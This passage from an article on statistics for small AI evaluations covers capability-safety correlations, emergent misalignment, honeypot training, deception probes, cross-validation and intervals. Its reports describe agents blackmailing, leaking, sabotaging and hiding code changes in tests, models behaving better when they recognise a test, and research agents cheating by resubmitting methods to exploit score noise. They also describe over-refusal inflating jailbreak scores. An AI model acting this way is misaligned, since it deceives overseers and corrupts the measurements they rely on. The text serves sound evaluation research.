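Another early result, a correlation between R-Judge specificity and the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU, is harder to attribute to luck alone. The correlation was 0.85 among the first nine models but 0.16 among 20. Two unrelated rankings of nine models would reach 0.85 less than 1 percent of the time. The audit compares four R-Judge scores with two knowledge tests, so there were several chances for a high correlation to arise by luck, but the early models may also have been an unusual group. In the 18-model panel, Meta's three Llama models have the three lowest specificities. If models like these also had the lowest knowledge scores in a small panel, specificity would appear to rise with knowledge.

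The answer also depends slightly on the scoring rule. Across the same 20 models, R-Judge's F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, while its balanced accuracy, which averages performance on safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71.

Wang and colleagues tested 21 models in fictional scenarios where an agent could blackmail someone or leak information. Models with higher scores on MMLU and GPQA tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety. In July 2026 they added 19 models, mainly to check this relation, and the correlation across all 40 weakened to −0.16. That figure still includes the 21 models that first suggested the relation. Among the 19 new models, which are the only held-out cases, the correlation was +0.07.

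The change in the correlation from −0.44 to −0.16 doesn't prove that the original relation was false, because the 95 percent interval for the change, −0.25 to +0.78, includes zero. Before collecting the last group of models, Wang and colleagues predicted that the combined correlation would fall between −0.20 and +0.25 and that its interval would exclude −0.44. The estimate fell in that range, but its interval included −0.44. They did not run AgentHarm on the new models, so its result of +0.02 is still based on 18 models.

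Wang and colleagues treat the whole audit as exploratory. They planned each stage after seeing earlier results, and their plans have no independent timestamps. Each model ran only once per benchmark. With 18 models, the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation only if its true size was about 0.62 or more. In the breakdown by developer, capability and good behavior in the blackmail and leaking scenarios had a correlation of exactly −1 among four Mistral models. Four models are too few to establish much, since two unrelated rankings of four agree or reverse perfectly one time in twelve.

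### Which safety scores agree?

One correlation in the audit looks more reliable. Across 19 models, safety on AgentHarm had a correlation of 0.72 with safety on StrongREJECT, after adjusting for capability. StrongREJECT is a set of forbidden requests, and in this comparison each came with a *jailbreak*, wording meant to get past a model's refusal training. Resampling whole developers gives a wide interval, from 0.17 to 0.97, that excludes zero, though it can include zero under favorable assumptions about two models that failed to complete AgentHarm. Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so their results should agree.

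*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found a similar pattern among nine safety benchmarks. Many of the rank correlations were very low, but the rankings from three jailbreak tests clearly agreed. Results from two sets of benchmarks therefore suggest that a model's willingness to help with harm is fairly consistent across tests, though its general "safety" may not be.

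The nine-benchmark comparison used data from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which examined how closely safety benchmarks follow capability. The paper gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, using the single factor that explained most of the variation across a dozen ordinary benchmarks. That score had a correlation of 0.79 with MT-Bench, a conversation test often used to measure alignment with human preferences, and 0.62 with Chatbot Arena. A developer could therefore raise a model's result on either benchmark by making the model more capable, and present this as progress on safety.

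With 26 models, an observed correlation of 0.79 has a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.90, so the MT-Bench finding is fairly secure. Benchmarks with mid-range correlations are harder to classify. Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 0.40 low, but an observed 0.40 would have an interval from about 0.02 to 0.68.

### Twenty percent or six percent misaligned?

A study can also have too few scenarios. Betley and colleagues (2025) reported that a language model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can start giving harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the rate of misaligned answers in the original study differed between two sets of questions. It was 20 percent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards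 because they elicited interesting behavior, and 6 percent on 48 questions registered in advance.

Suppose a model gives misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight of 48 questions and 3 percent of the time on the other 40. The average is about 6 percent, but a researcher who presents only the eight most striking questions will report 20 percent. Asking those eight questions again would correct only for the ones that had looked striking by chance.

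Real differences between questions seem to matter here. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. They used a model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict which questions would later draw bad answers, which would be impossible if the differences were only noise.

Striking answers to a few selected questions are good evidence that a behavior exists, because one reproducible case is enough to refute the claim that narrow training never causes it. Betley and colleagues compared their model with one trained on secure code and saw misalignment only in the model trained on insecure code, so the questions are unlikely to be the cause. The eight questions can't show how often the behavior occurs, because they were chosen for their high rate of misaligned answers. The 6 percent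 figure avoids this selection problem, but it isn't the rate in ordinary use either, because researchers wrote the 48 questions to look for misalignment.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 new prompts in eight categories, such as deception and self-preservation. Each prompt is the start of a sentence that the model completes, and none suggests a harmful ending. GPT-4o, the main model in the original study, again became more misaligned after training on insecure code, by 13.4 percentage points. Twelve open models were each trained twice with different random seeds. Two were clearly affected both times, three once, and seven not at all. The effect therefore held up on new prompts, but a researcher who had seen only GPT-4o would have overestimated how many models it affects.

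The new study also draws some conclusions from few models. It reports that larger models are more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models and a 95 percent interval of about 0.19 to 0.89. The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, also showed by far the largest effect. The correlation rose to 0.90 when the training data were medical instead of code, but that result doesn't come from a new set of models.

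Schreiber and Goldstein also propose stopping training early as a remedy. They picked the last saved version of each model that showed no significant misalignment on their prompts, and it had usually learned most of the coding task. But they used the same prompts to choose the version and to show that it was safe. On adversarial prompts, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved about as well as the version trained on secure code, while the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned version.

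Later work tends to use more questions. For example, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) keeps the original questions but adds five other measures, one with 4,174 questions.

### Changing one detail of a scenario

A larger set of scenarios can still share an assumption. In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, Choi and Kwon (2026) took 351 multiple-choice dilemmas from a safety benchmark and added an update to each that made the usual safe answer harmful. For instance, an AI system should normally leave running programs alone, but not if one of them is encrypting a company's files for ransom. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly before the update kept the same answer.

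All 12 models scored above 90 percent on the 125 dilemmas about scarce resources before the update. Afterwards, Qwen3-32B wrongly kept its answer in 13.7 percent of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 90.0 percent. Similar updates to commonsense questions caused about half as many errors on average, so the models weren't simply bad at following updates.

Choi and Kwon conclude that original accuracy doesn't predict this failure, but their figures for the resource dilemmas suggest it might. Across the 12 models, original accuracy and the failure rate correlate at about +0.57, so models with better scores tended to fail more often. The 95 percent interval runs from about zero to 0.86, and it would take more models to tell whether the correlation is real.

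This is a shift in the task rather than overfitting. Still, the results for Llama-3.1-8B show the risk of relying on one safety score. It had the highest AgentHarm safety in Wang and colleagues' panel, but it labeled nearly all harmless records unsafe, and here it rarely changed its answer when the safe choice changed. Choi and Kwon attribute its failures to limited ability, since it often gave bare refusals.

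### Training against a safety test

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually clear comparison of training that carried over and training that didn't. The researchers wanted to stop Claude models from misbehaving in *honeypots*, fictional scenarios that tempt an AI agent to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of cases.

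The model was trained on scenarios similar to the honeypot tests. About 10,000 examples in which the AI resisted the temptation lowered the model's rate of misaligned behavior on those tests only to 15 percent. Examples that also explained the AI's ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3 percent, and nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1 percent. Despite the low honeypot rates, this training did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits, which cover a broader range of behavior.

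A different data set worked better. In it, the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, so the AI itself is never tempted. This data set lowered the honeypot rate by the same amount with about a 28th as much text, and the resulting model also did better on the audits. Kutasov and colleagues tracked the honeypot results while trying many variants of their training data, so the best variant's honeypot score probably makes it look slightly better than it is. The audits are better evidence because they differ much more from what the researchers were optimizing.

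Released models fit this picture. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that Opus 4.5's zero rate on the honeypots covers only the scenarios they tested. Even in those scenarios, a finite test can miss rare failures. In later case studies on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic explored new simulated workplaces and still found agents altering records and hiding a code change. Like the eight striking questions, these cases show that the behavior exists but give little evidence of how common it is.

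Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested AI agents that search for training methods by trial and error. The agents worked on ten problems, including deception, jailbreaks and flattery. A separate program measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed. For example, a method that raises a benchmark score from 60 to 80 percent closes half the gap.

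When the agents optimized for a single benchmark, they mostly overfitted to it. On a test of hidden instructions, the winning method closed 70.9 percent of the gap, but on two unseen tests of the same problem it closed 2.0 and −11.9 percent. In three larger searches on jailbreaks, each using a different benchmark, scores improved on that benchmark, but average scores on the unseen ones changed by no more than three points. Refusing more requests was a good way to score well on one test. On the jailbreak test HarmBench, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80.1 percent of the gap, compared with 28.6 percent for those that passed.

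In the main experiments, the agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. Their score was a geometric mean, which multiplies the results together, so it dropped to zero if any benchmark failed to improve. Under this rule, the winning method for hidden instructions would have scored zero. The top method for each of the ten problems then beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also reduced bad behavior in almost all the simulated conversations used as a further test, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

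Chen and colleagues used the unseen benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to put through those further tests, so their final test was the conversations, which had not influenced any choice. For each of two problems, they audited four methods from different places in the ranking. For deception, the audit score (lower is safer) fell from 8.1 for one of the worst methods to 5.4 for a middling one, but the winner scored 5.7. For hidden instructions, a middling method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. The last stretch of optimization apparently did little to improve the audit scores, although four methods are too few to show why.

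Some agents tried to exploit noise in the scores. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get another chance at a higher score, and one of these reruns reached the top three by luck.

A model can also overfit to the judge that grades it. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers trained agents on grades from one language model, then had a different language model grade them on 72 held-out tasks. If the agents had learned only what the first judge rewards, the second would be less likely to give them high grades.

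### Deception detectors on new data

Some researchers try to detect lies from a language model's internal activity instead of its behavior. They train a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses the numbers computed inside the model to estimate whether the model is being deceptive. The probe can easily learn some other feature that happens to separate the honest and deceptive training examples.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) describes how a probe can pass a held-out test without detecting deception. One of its data sets has 2,000 answers to factual questions, half honest and half deliberately false. The two conditions differ only in an instruction at the start. If that instruction also changes the style of the answers, a probe can separate them by style alone. Holding out a fifth of the examples for testing doesn't reveal the problem, because the same instructions produced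 those examples too. Chemists had the same difficulty when closely related compounds ended up in both the training and test sets. The paper therefore also includes lies told in role-play and answers that contradict what the model appears to believe.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), researchers trained probes on short true and false statements, then tested them on ten separate sets of more realistic deception. This is external validation, but some results also depended on using test data to choose a probe. The researchers chose the best all-round probe using 50 examples from each of three test sets, leaving seven sets that played no part in the choice. For another result, they tried every probe on each set and reported the best one. They call this an oracle because it shows what a perfect choice of probe could achieve, but making that choice for a new kind of deception would require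 labeled examples of it.

Broader training data may help. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes trained on 163,016 transcripts effectively detect sabotage and catch deception that a model doesn't put into words, in tests that included models with hidden goals. But the transcripts come from only 28 families, so for a claim about new kinds of deception, the relevant sample size is closer to 28 than to 163,016. It may be even smaller, because 19 of the families adapt existing data sets by adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?"

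### When a model recognizes the test

An AI model may behave better when it can tell that someone is testing it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 percent of situations that it takes to be real, but in only 2 percent of those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 80 percent of an evaluator's scenarios, the measured rate will be

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%

There is no statistical overfitting here, because new scenarios of the same kind would also give 5.6 percent. Testing ten thousand of them would make that figure very precise, but it would still be far below the 20 percent in real use. If training then taught the model to recognize 95 percent of the scenarios as tests, the measured rate would fall to 2.9 percent, even though the model would behave no better when it thinks the situation is real.

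Test recognition could explain part of Anthropic's honeypot result. The models that Kutasov and colleagues used had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the scenarios, so they couldn't have read about them there. But later training on thousands of similar honeypots might have taught a model what a honeypot looks like. Its honeypot score would then improve while its score on different audits stayed the same, which would also happen if the model had learned good behavior only for those situations. Telling these explanations apart requires measuring whether the model recognizes the test. Chen and colleagues did this in their experiments on larger models and rejected any training method that increased recognition, though such a check could miss some cases.

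Artificial scenarios can also make a model look worse than it is. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude sometimes read a honeypot as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in fiction often do. In one scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

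## How should a small evaluation be validated?

Chemists disagree about whether to set aside a separate test set when they have only a few dozen cases. Cross-validation usually makes better use of so little data, if the analyst repeats every data-driven choice in each round. The left-out cases should also differ from the training cases in the way that future cases will. A panel of four or five AI models is too small for any of these methods to support firm conclusions.

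### Separate test cases or cross-validation?

Golbraikh and Tropsha require separate test compounds because they found no relation between a model's leave-one-out score, q², and its accuracy on new compounds. Tropsha (2010) likewise warns in a set of slides that only a small fraction of models with a q² above 0.6 predict accurately.

Hawkins, Basak and Mills (2003), in *Assessing Model Fit by Cross-Validation*, argue instead that when a chemist has dozens of compounds rather than hundreds, holding some back is wasteful and cross-validation is much better, as long as the chemist does it properly. They support this with theory and a study of a large data set.

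With only 30 AI models, setting ten aside for testing is wasteful. It leaves 20 for fitting, which makes the equation worse, and the analyst then has only ten errors to judge it by. Suppose the equation's typical error is really 5 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, an estimate of it from ten AI models will fall between 2.8 and 7.2 points 95 percent of the time, so a lucky draw can make a poor equation look good. Cross-validation provides 30 errors, which would narrow the range to 3.7 to 6.3 points if they were independent.

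Both sides can be right because they mean different uses of cross-validation. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty* (Baumann and Baumann, 2014) reports that the original version of Golbraikh and Tropsha's method searched for the descriptors with the highest q². That q² was too high for the same reason that the best of ten noisy scores is too high. In a proper cross-validation, the chemist repeats the search each time a compound is left out, without using that compound.

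A separate test set does have some advantages over cross-validation. It tests one finished equation, whereas cross-validation tests the procedure that produced it. It is also harder to misuse by accident, because the test cases are clearly off limits during the search. Distrust of cross-validation dates back to at least 1974, when the statistician Mervyn Stone proposed a nested form of it and a commentator compared his handling of statistics to Uri Geller's bending of metal.

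Holding out ten AI models drawn at random from a panel of 30 can reveal that an equation fits noise, as good cross-validation also can. But it can't show how well the equation would work on a different kind of AI model, because the ten are no more novel than the other 20.

### Nested cross-validation on 30 AI models

Suppose an analyst wants to predict safety scores from 100 candidate predictors, such as other benchmark scores, and has results for 30 AI models. The analyst has to decide how many predictors to use and which ones. *Nested cross-validation* makes these choices in an inner loop and tests them in an outer one:

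1. Divide the 30 AI models at random into ten groups of three, and set one group aside.
2. Divide the other 27 into nine groups of three and hide one. Rank the 100 predictors by their correlation with safety in the remaining 24, fit equations with the top one, two, three, four and five predictors, and use each equation to predict the hidden three.
3. Repeat step 2 for all nine groups, and see which number of predictors gives the smallest total error.
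4. Rank the predictors again on all 27, fit an equation with that number of predictors, and predict the three AI models from step 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until each of the ten groups has been the one set aside.

The 30 errors from step 4 give the estimate. The smallest error from step 3 should not replace it, because the analyst chose that error for being the smallest. To get an equation to use in practice, the analyst runs the same selection on all 30 AI models.

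Choosing predictors before cross-validation, rather than within each round, can greatly inflate q². Suppose all 100 predictors are random numbers. If the analyst first picks the five that correlate best with safety across all 30 AI models, and then runs leave-one-out cross-validation, q² will average about 0.3, which looks like a modest but real ability to predict. If the analyst picks five predictors afresh in every round, without the left-out AI model, q² will average about −0.5. The negative figure better reflects performance on new AI models, where the equation's squared error would be about 1.4 times that of guessing the average.

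In *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, Krstajic, Buturovic and colleagues (2014) list selecting predictors before splitting the data as the first pitfall. They allow some screening beforehand, such as dropping predictors that hardly vary, because it doesn't use the outcomes. They also warn against relying on a single random division of the data into groups. In their own work, they repeat nested cross-validation 50 times and report the lowest and highest error along with the average.

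The ten outer rounds may well choose different predictors. Baumann and Baumann recommend counting how often each predictor is chosen. If the choice keeps changing, the final equation may still predict reasonably well, but it would be a mistake to read it as an explanation of what makes AI models safe.

### How accurate are the nested estimates?

Baumann and Baumann checked the method on two chemical data sets large enough to leave some molecules for an independent test. They drew a small sample, ran nested cross-validation on it, and compared the estimated error with the error on molecules outside the sample. They did this 400 times for solubility in water and 100 times for relatives of artemisinin, a malaria drug. The table gives the average squared errors when each outer round left out two molecules.

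| Data | Sample size | Inner loop | Outer loop | Independent molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility | 60 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| Artemisinin relatives | 100 | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.02 |

On average, the outer loop estimated the prediction error almost exactly, while the inner loop underestimated it by about a third for solubility and almost half for artemisinin. The inner estimate could even fall when the real error rose. When Baumann and Baumann left out 52 artemisinin relatives at a time instead of two, the equations had less data and their error on independent molecules rose from 1.02 to 1.43. But the inner estimate fell from 0.56 to 0.50, probably because a search through fewer molecules can fit noise more easily.

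They found the same in simulated data with 80 cases and 21 predictors, six of which had real effects. The outer estimate was within 1.5 percent of the true error on average. The inner estimate was too low when the inner loop left out one case at a time, and too high when it left out 80 percent of them. Leaving out some share in between would give the right estimate, but only because two errors would cancel.

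Outer groups of one case each keep the fitting data close to full size, but in the simulation their errors varied widely from round to round. Larger groups gave steadier errors but left less data for fitting the equations. Baumann and Baumann suggest leaving out about 10 percent of the cases, which is three AI models in a panel of 30.

These results show that the outer estimate is right on average over hundreds of samples, but an evaluator has only one. With independent, normally distributed errors, an estimate of the squared error would have a standard error of about 18 percent of its value with 60 cases and about 26 percent with 30. Trying many versions of the nested procedure and keeping the best-scoring one would also bring back selection bias, as Baumann and Baumann point out.

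The independent molecules were drawn at random from the same collections as the samples. The agreement therefore supports nested cross-validation for new cases similar to those in the samples, but most claims about AI models cover a wider range of cases.

### Splits that match the intended use

Suppose the 30 AI models come from six developers with five each. Leaving out three at random then has the same weakness as randomly splitting families of related compounds. An equation could do well by recognizing the developer, perhaps from a typical pattern of benchmark scores, and still fail on a company it has no data for. To test for this, the analyst can leave out whole groups:

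| Left out together | Tests predictions for | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| All of one developer's AI models | An unfamiliar developer | AI models stronger than any in the panel |
| All tasks in one family | New kinds of task of similar length and difficulty | Longer or harder tasks |
| Everything after a date | AI models released soon after the cut-off | Later changes in how developers train AI models |

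Leaving out a developer is a weak test if that developer's AI models fall in the middle of the panel's range, as was probably true of most of the model families Bowyer and colleagues held out. Six developers also provide only six separate tests, however many AI models each has released. The inner loop should leave out whole developers too. Otherwise, selection will favor predictors that identify developers, and the outer loop will only show afterward that the resulting equation is poor.

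This test is easy to confuse with a simpler check, in which the analyst drops a developer and recalculates the result. When Merrill and colleagues dropped each of seven developers in turn, the correlation between capability and forecast accuracy in their strategy game stayed between −0.35 and −0.53. They also drew 10,000 panels, each with one random AI model from each release lineage, and the correlation was negative in every panel. So no single developer or set of near-duplicates produced the negative correlation. But all 10,000 panels came from the same 28 AI models, and nobody used the correlation to predict the accuracy of an AI model outside that group.

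Holding out task families has a similar limit. As with METR's tasks, it can't test predictions for tasks longer than any in the suite.

A split by date comes closest to a real forecast, but only if the analyst uses nothing from after the cut-off to choose or fit the method. Information from the future leaks in if AI models released later helped to estimate the difficulty of the items, or if the analyst chose the method after seeing how it did on those models. A single cut-off gives only one test. Moving it forward three months at a time gives more, but AI models released in the same quarter often share new training methods, so the predictions for them may all be wrong in the same direction. Accurate predictions for last year's releases are good evidence that the method will work on AI models that continue last year's trends, but much weaker evidence that it will work on the first model that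 departs from them.

When a claim covers unfamiliar AI models on unfamiliar tasks, the analyst has to leave both the test models and the test tasks out of the fitting data. A small data set may then have too little left for fitting, in which case it can't support the claim.

### Shuffling the outcomes

A *permutation test*, such as Kubinyi's shuffling of activities among compounds, estimates how strong a result the same search would find by chance. The analyst shuffles the safety scores among the 30 AI models, repeats the entire selection from all 100 predictors, records the best result, and does this perhaps a thousand times. The p-value is the share of results at least as strong as the real one, with the real data counted as one of the shuffles.

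If the 100 predictors are independent noise, the strongest correlation with the scores across 30 AI models will typically be about 0.48, and it will exceed 0.60 in one search out of twenty. A single predictor chosen in advance needs a correlation of only 0.36 to pass the usual 5 percent test. An analyst who shuffles the scores but keeps the winning predictor fixed will get a threshold near 0.36. That threshold is too low because it doesn't account for the search among 100 predictors, the same problem as in Kubinyi's antimycin data.

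Real predictors are correlated, so searching through them is like searching through a smaller number of independent ones. The permutation test accounts for this automatically because shuffling the outcomes leaves the correlations among the predictors intact.

When a panel has very few AI models, the p-value for the correlation between two rankings can't go below a fairly high minimum. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, and two of those (the same ranking and its exact reverse) give a correlation as strong as perfect agreement. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/24, or 0.083. With five models it is 2/120, or 0.017.

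Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) faced this limit in *CIVWORLDBENCH*. Their benchmark tests how well language models predict events in a simulated strategy game, and they wanted to know whether its scores track real-world forecasting. Only four of their models appeared on one of the forecasting leaderboards. The correlation was about 0.87, which is too low to be significant at the 5 percent level with only four models. Leaving out one model at a time gave correlations from 0.455 to 1.000.

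To get more data, Li and colleagues pooled four sets of leaderboard results, which gave 20 pairs of scores from ten AI models. They shuffled the benchmark scores between models and kept each model's pairs together, which is the right way to shuffle grouped data because pairs from the same model are not independent. The pooled correlation was 0.73, with a p-value of 0.009. Li and colleagues had fixed the weights of their benchmark score in advance, but they refined the rules for which leaderboard entries counted after looking at existing results, and the shuffles did not repeat that step.

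A low p-value also rules out only the absence of any relation, and a new benchmark should show more than that. Li and colleagues propose theirs as a measure of forecasting ability rather than of general capability. But on three of the four leaderboards, a general capability index followed the results slightly more closely than their benchmark did for the same AI models. The fourth comparison favored their benchmark but included only three AI models. The permutation test cannot show whether the benchmark measures forecasting ability in particular, since two measures of general capability would pass it too.

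Related AI models also need care, because free shuffling treats them as interchangeable with all the others. One option is to shuffle only among models from the same developer. Merrill and colleagues did this for ten OpenAI models and found a correlation of −0.80 between capability and forecast accuracy (p = 0.008). Differences between companies can't explain that result, but several of the ten models are different sizes of one release, so they are still related.

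Passing a permutation test doesn't make an equation useful for prediction, as the antimycin data showed.

### Protecting a test from repeated use

A developer who uses the same test after every change learns a little about the test items from each score, even when the items are hidden. Two methods from 2015 limit how much the developer can learn this way.

The *reusable holdout*, by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, has the developer work on one set of items and access a second set only through a program. For each new version of the system, the program compares the scores on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold, the program returns only the score on the first set. If they differ by more, it returns the score on the second set with random noise added.

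With a threshold of 4 points, if a version scores 82 on the developer's items and 80 on the guarded ones, the developer sees 82, which reveals very little about the guarded items. If a version scores 90 and 80, the developer sees about 81, a sign that most of the recent gain was overfitting. Each such warning uses up part of a fixed budget, and the developer needs new items when it runs out.

The method works best with thousands of items. On 50 guarded items, the measured accuracy of a system with a true accuracy of 70 percent has a standard error of 6.5 points, so chance alone would exceed a 4-point threshold more than half the time. A 13-point threshold would avoid most false alarms, but it would also miss ten points of overfitting.

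Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the *Ladder* for public leaderboards. It displays a new score only if that score beats the previous best by some minimum step, and otherwise repeats the previous best. In the earlier example of the customer-service agent, a worthless change raised the score on 100 tasks by 4 points. A Ladder with a 5-point step would have shown no improvement, and the developer would have had no reason to keep the change. It would also have hidden a real 4-point improvement.

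The Ladder's guarantee covers the best score so far and holds for a very large number of submissions. But the guaranteed error shrinks only with about the cube root of the number of items, so halving the error takes roughly eight times as many items. Neither method helps if the items leak.

### Private test items

Keeping items private guards against leaks, since developers can't train on tasks they have never seen. If the evaluator randomly splits the items into public and private parts, as Kaggle does, a large gap between the two scores suggests leakage or overfitting on the public part.

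Comparing scores on two halves of a small evaluation can reliably detect only large differences. Suppose an evaluator splits 50 items in half and an AI model's true accuracy is 70 percent on both halves. The difference between its two scores has a standard error of 13 points, so only a gap of about 25 points or more would be clearly distinguishable from chance. An evaluator with 50 good items may do better to keep all of them private and publish a few similar examples.

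Secrecy also has drawbacks. Outsiders can't check the items for mistakes, and public access helped people find the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro. Testing a closed AI model usually means sending the items to its developer's servers, so the evaluator has to trust the developer not to keep them. Private items also become less useful as a held-out test if the evaluator reports a score for every version a developer submits, so some evaluators replace part of the set regularly.

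### Writing the plan first

*Pre-registration* means writing down the analysis plan before seeing the data, ideally in a public archive that records the date. For a panel of AI models, the plan should specify the predictor, the outcome, the rule for including models, the treatment of duplicates and failed runs, and the result that would count against the hypothesis.

With 30 AI models, a correlation must reach 0.60 to be significant if it is the best of 100 predictors, but only 0.36 if the analysis plan names a single predictor. That is a large gain in sensitivity for so small a sample. The only drawback is that the analyst can't search all 100 predictors for a significant result, though they can still explore the other 99 if the report labels those results as exploratory.

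A vague plan gives much less protection. Before testing measles or influenza data, Merrill and colleagues predicted that more capable AI models would do worse where a series grows faster than linearly and may then reverse. They found the effect for measles but not for influenza, and explain that even the most explosive flu epidemics in their data overshot much less than the worst measles outbreaks. That explanation may be correct, but flu epidemics also grow quickly and then decline, so the effect could have counted as support if it had appeared there. The flu data would have been a real test if the researchers had set a minimum overshoot in advance.

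Nobody can fully pre-register an analysis of scores that are already public, because the analyst may have noticed the pattern on a leaderboard before writing the plan. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem in their safety audit by predicting a range before they tested their last group of AI models, although readers can't check the timing. A stricter approach would be to publish the fitted equation and its predictions with a dated record, wait for new AI models to come out, and score the predictions without refitting the equation. This takes months, and the first few models will give only a rough answer, but they can't have influenced the equation.

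## Which estimates and intervals suit small evaluations?

For a single pass rate on a few dozen items, a Wilson or Bayesian interval gives a more accurate margin of error than the usual normal-approximation interval. Related items, rare failures and comparisons among many systems each require a further adjustment. None of these methods can correct for task types the evaluation left out, or for a panel with too few independent AI models.

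### One score on 20 items

Suppose an AI model passes 18 of 20 independent items. The normal interval takes the observed pass rate θ̂ and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

θ̂ ± 1.96 √(θ̂(1 − θ̂) / N)

If a model passes 18 of 20 items, the 95 percent interval calculated as the pass rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is 76.9 to 103.1 percent, although no pass rate can exceed 100. If the model passes all 20, the standard error is zero and the interval contains only 100 percent, even though 20 items can't prove that the model never fails.

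Both problems arise because the formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate, which may be far from the true one. The Wilson interval instead gives each possible true rate θ its own standard error, and keeps every θ that satisfies

|θ̂ − θ| ≤ 1.96 √(θ(1 − θ) / N)

If the true rate were 70 percent, the standard error would be 10.2 points. The observed 90 percent would then be 1.95 standard errors above the true rate, so the interval just includes 70 percent.

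A simple Bayesian interval starts with a uniform prior, which treats all true pass rates as equally likely, and updates it with the results. The updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + passes and 1 + failures, and the interval is its middle 95 percent.

| Result | Normal | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 76.9 to 103.1 | 69.9 to 97.2 | 69.6 to 97.0 |
| 20 of 20 | 100 to 100 | 83.9 to 100 | 83.9 to 99.9 |
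| 180 of 200 | 85.8 to 94.2 | 85.1 to 93.4 | 85.1 to 93.4 |

If the true pass rate is 90 percent, the normal interval contains it in only 88 percent of 20-item evaluations, while the Wilson interval contains it in 96 percent. With 200 items, the choice of interval hardly matters at this pass rate.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured this kind of failure by simulating evaluations with 3 to 100 items, over many true rates, and counting how often each interval contained the true rate. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal interval for large samples.) Even with 100 items, the 95 percent normal interval contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results, also did poorly. If all 20 items in an evaluation pass, every resample contains only passes, so the bootstrap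 interval collapses to zero width too. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items.

The Bayesian intervals had an advantage in the main simulation because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the uniform prior that the intervals assume, which guarantees the right coverage on average. When they drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the normal ones.

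The Wilson interval needs no prior, but *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that its coverage could drop to 89 percent with 11 items and a true rate of 95 percent. An evaluator who needs at least 95 percent coverage at every true rate can use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is wider. For 18 passes out of 20, it runs from 68.3 to 98.8 percent.

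### Items that share a source

All these intervals assume independent items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to adjust the standard error when items come in clusters, such as several questions about one passage of text:

SE²_clustered = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ is the score on item i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different items in the same cluster. If a model tends to get all the questions about a passage right or all of them wrong, the products in the sum are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

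Miller applied the formula to MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages. The standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points, so the 2,500 items gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test, the standard error tripled.

Miller's formula works well with hundreds of clusters. With only a few, it tends to underestimate the standard error, and Bowyer and colleagues found that it didn't produce correct intervals in small evaluations. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows how large the error can be. Qiu tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of a mathematics problem from one template. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten variants from each of ten templates.

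In the second case, intervals that treated the 100 problems as independent contained the score on the full pool only 51 percent of the time. Resampling whole templates instead of single problems raised coverage to 85 percent. In a similar test with 40 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified, resampling whole code repositories gave 53 percent coverage when the tasks came from two repositories. Coverage was zero when all the tasks came from one repository, because there was no way to estimate how much repositories differ.

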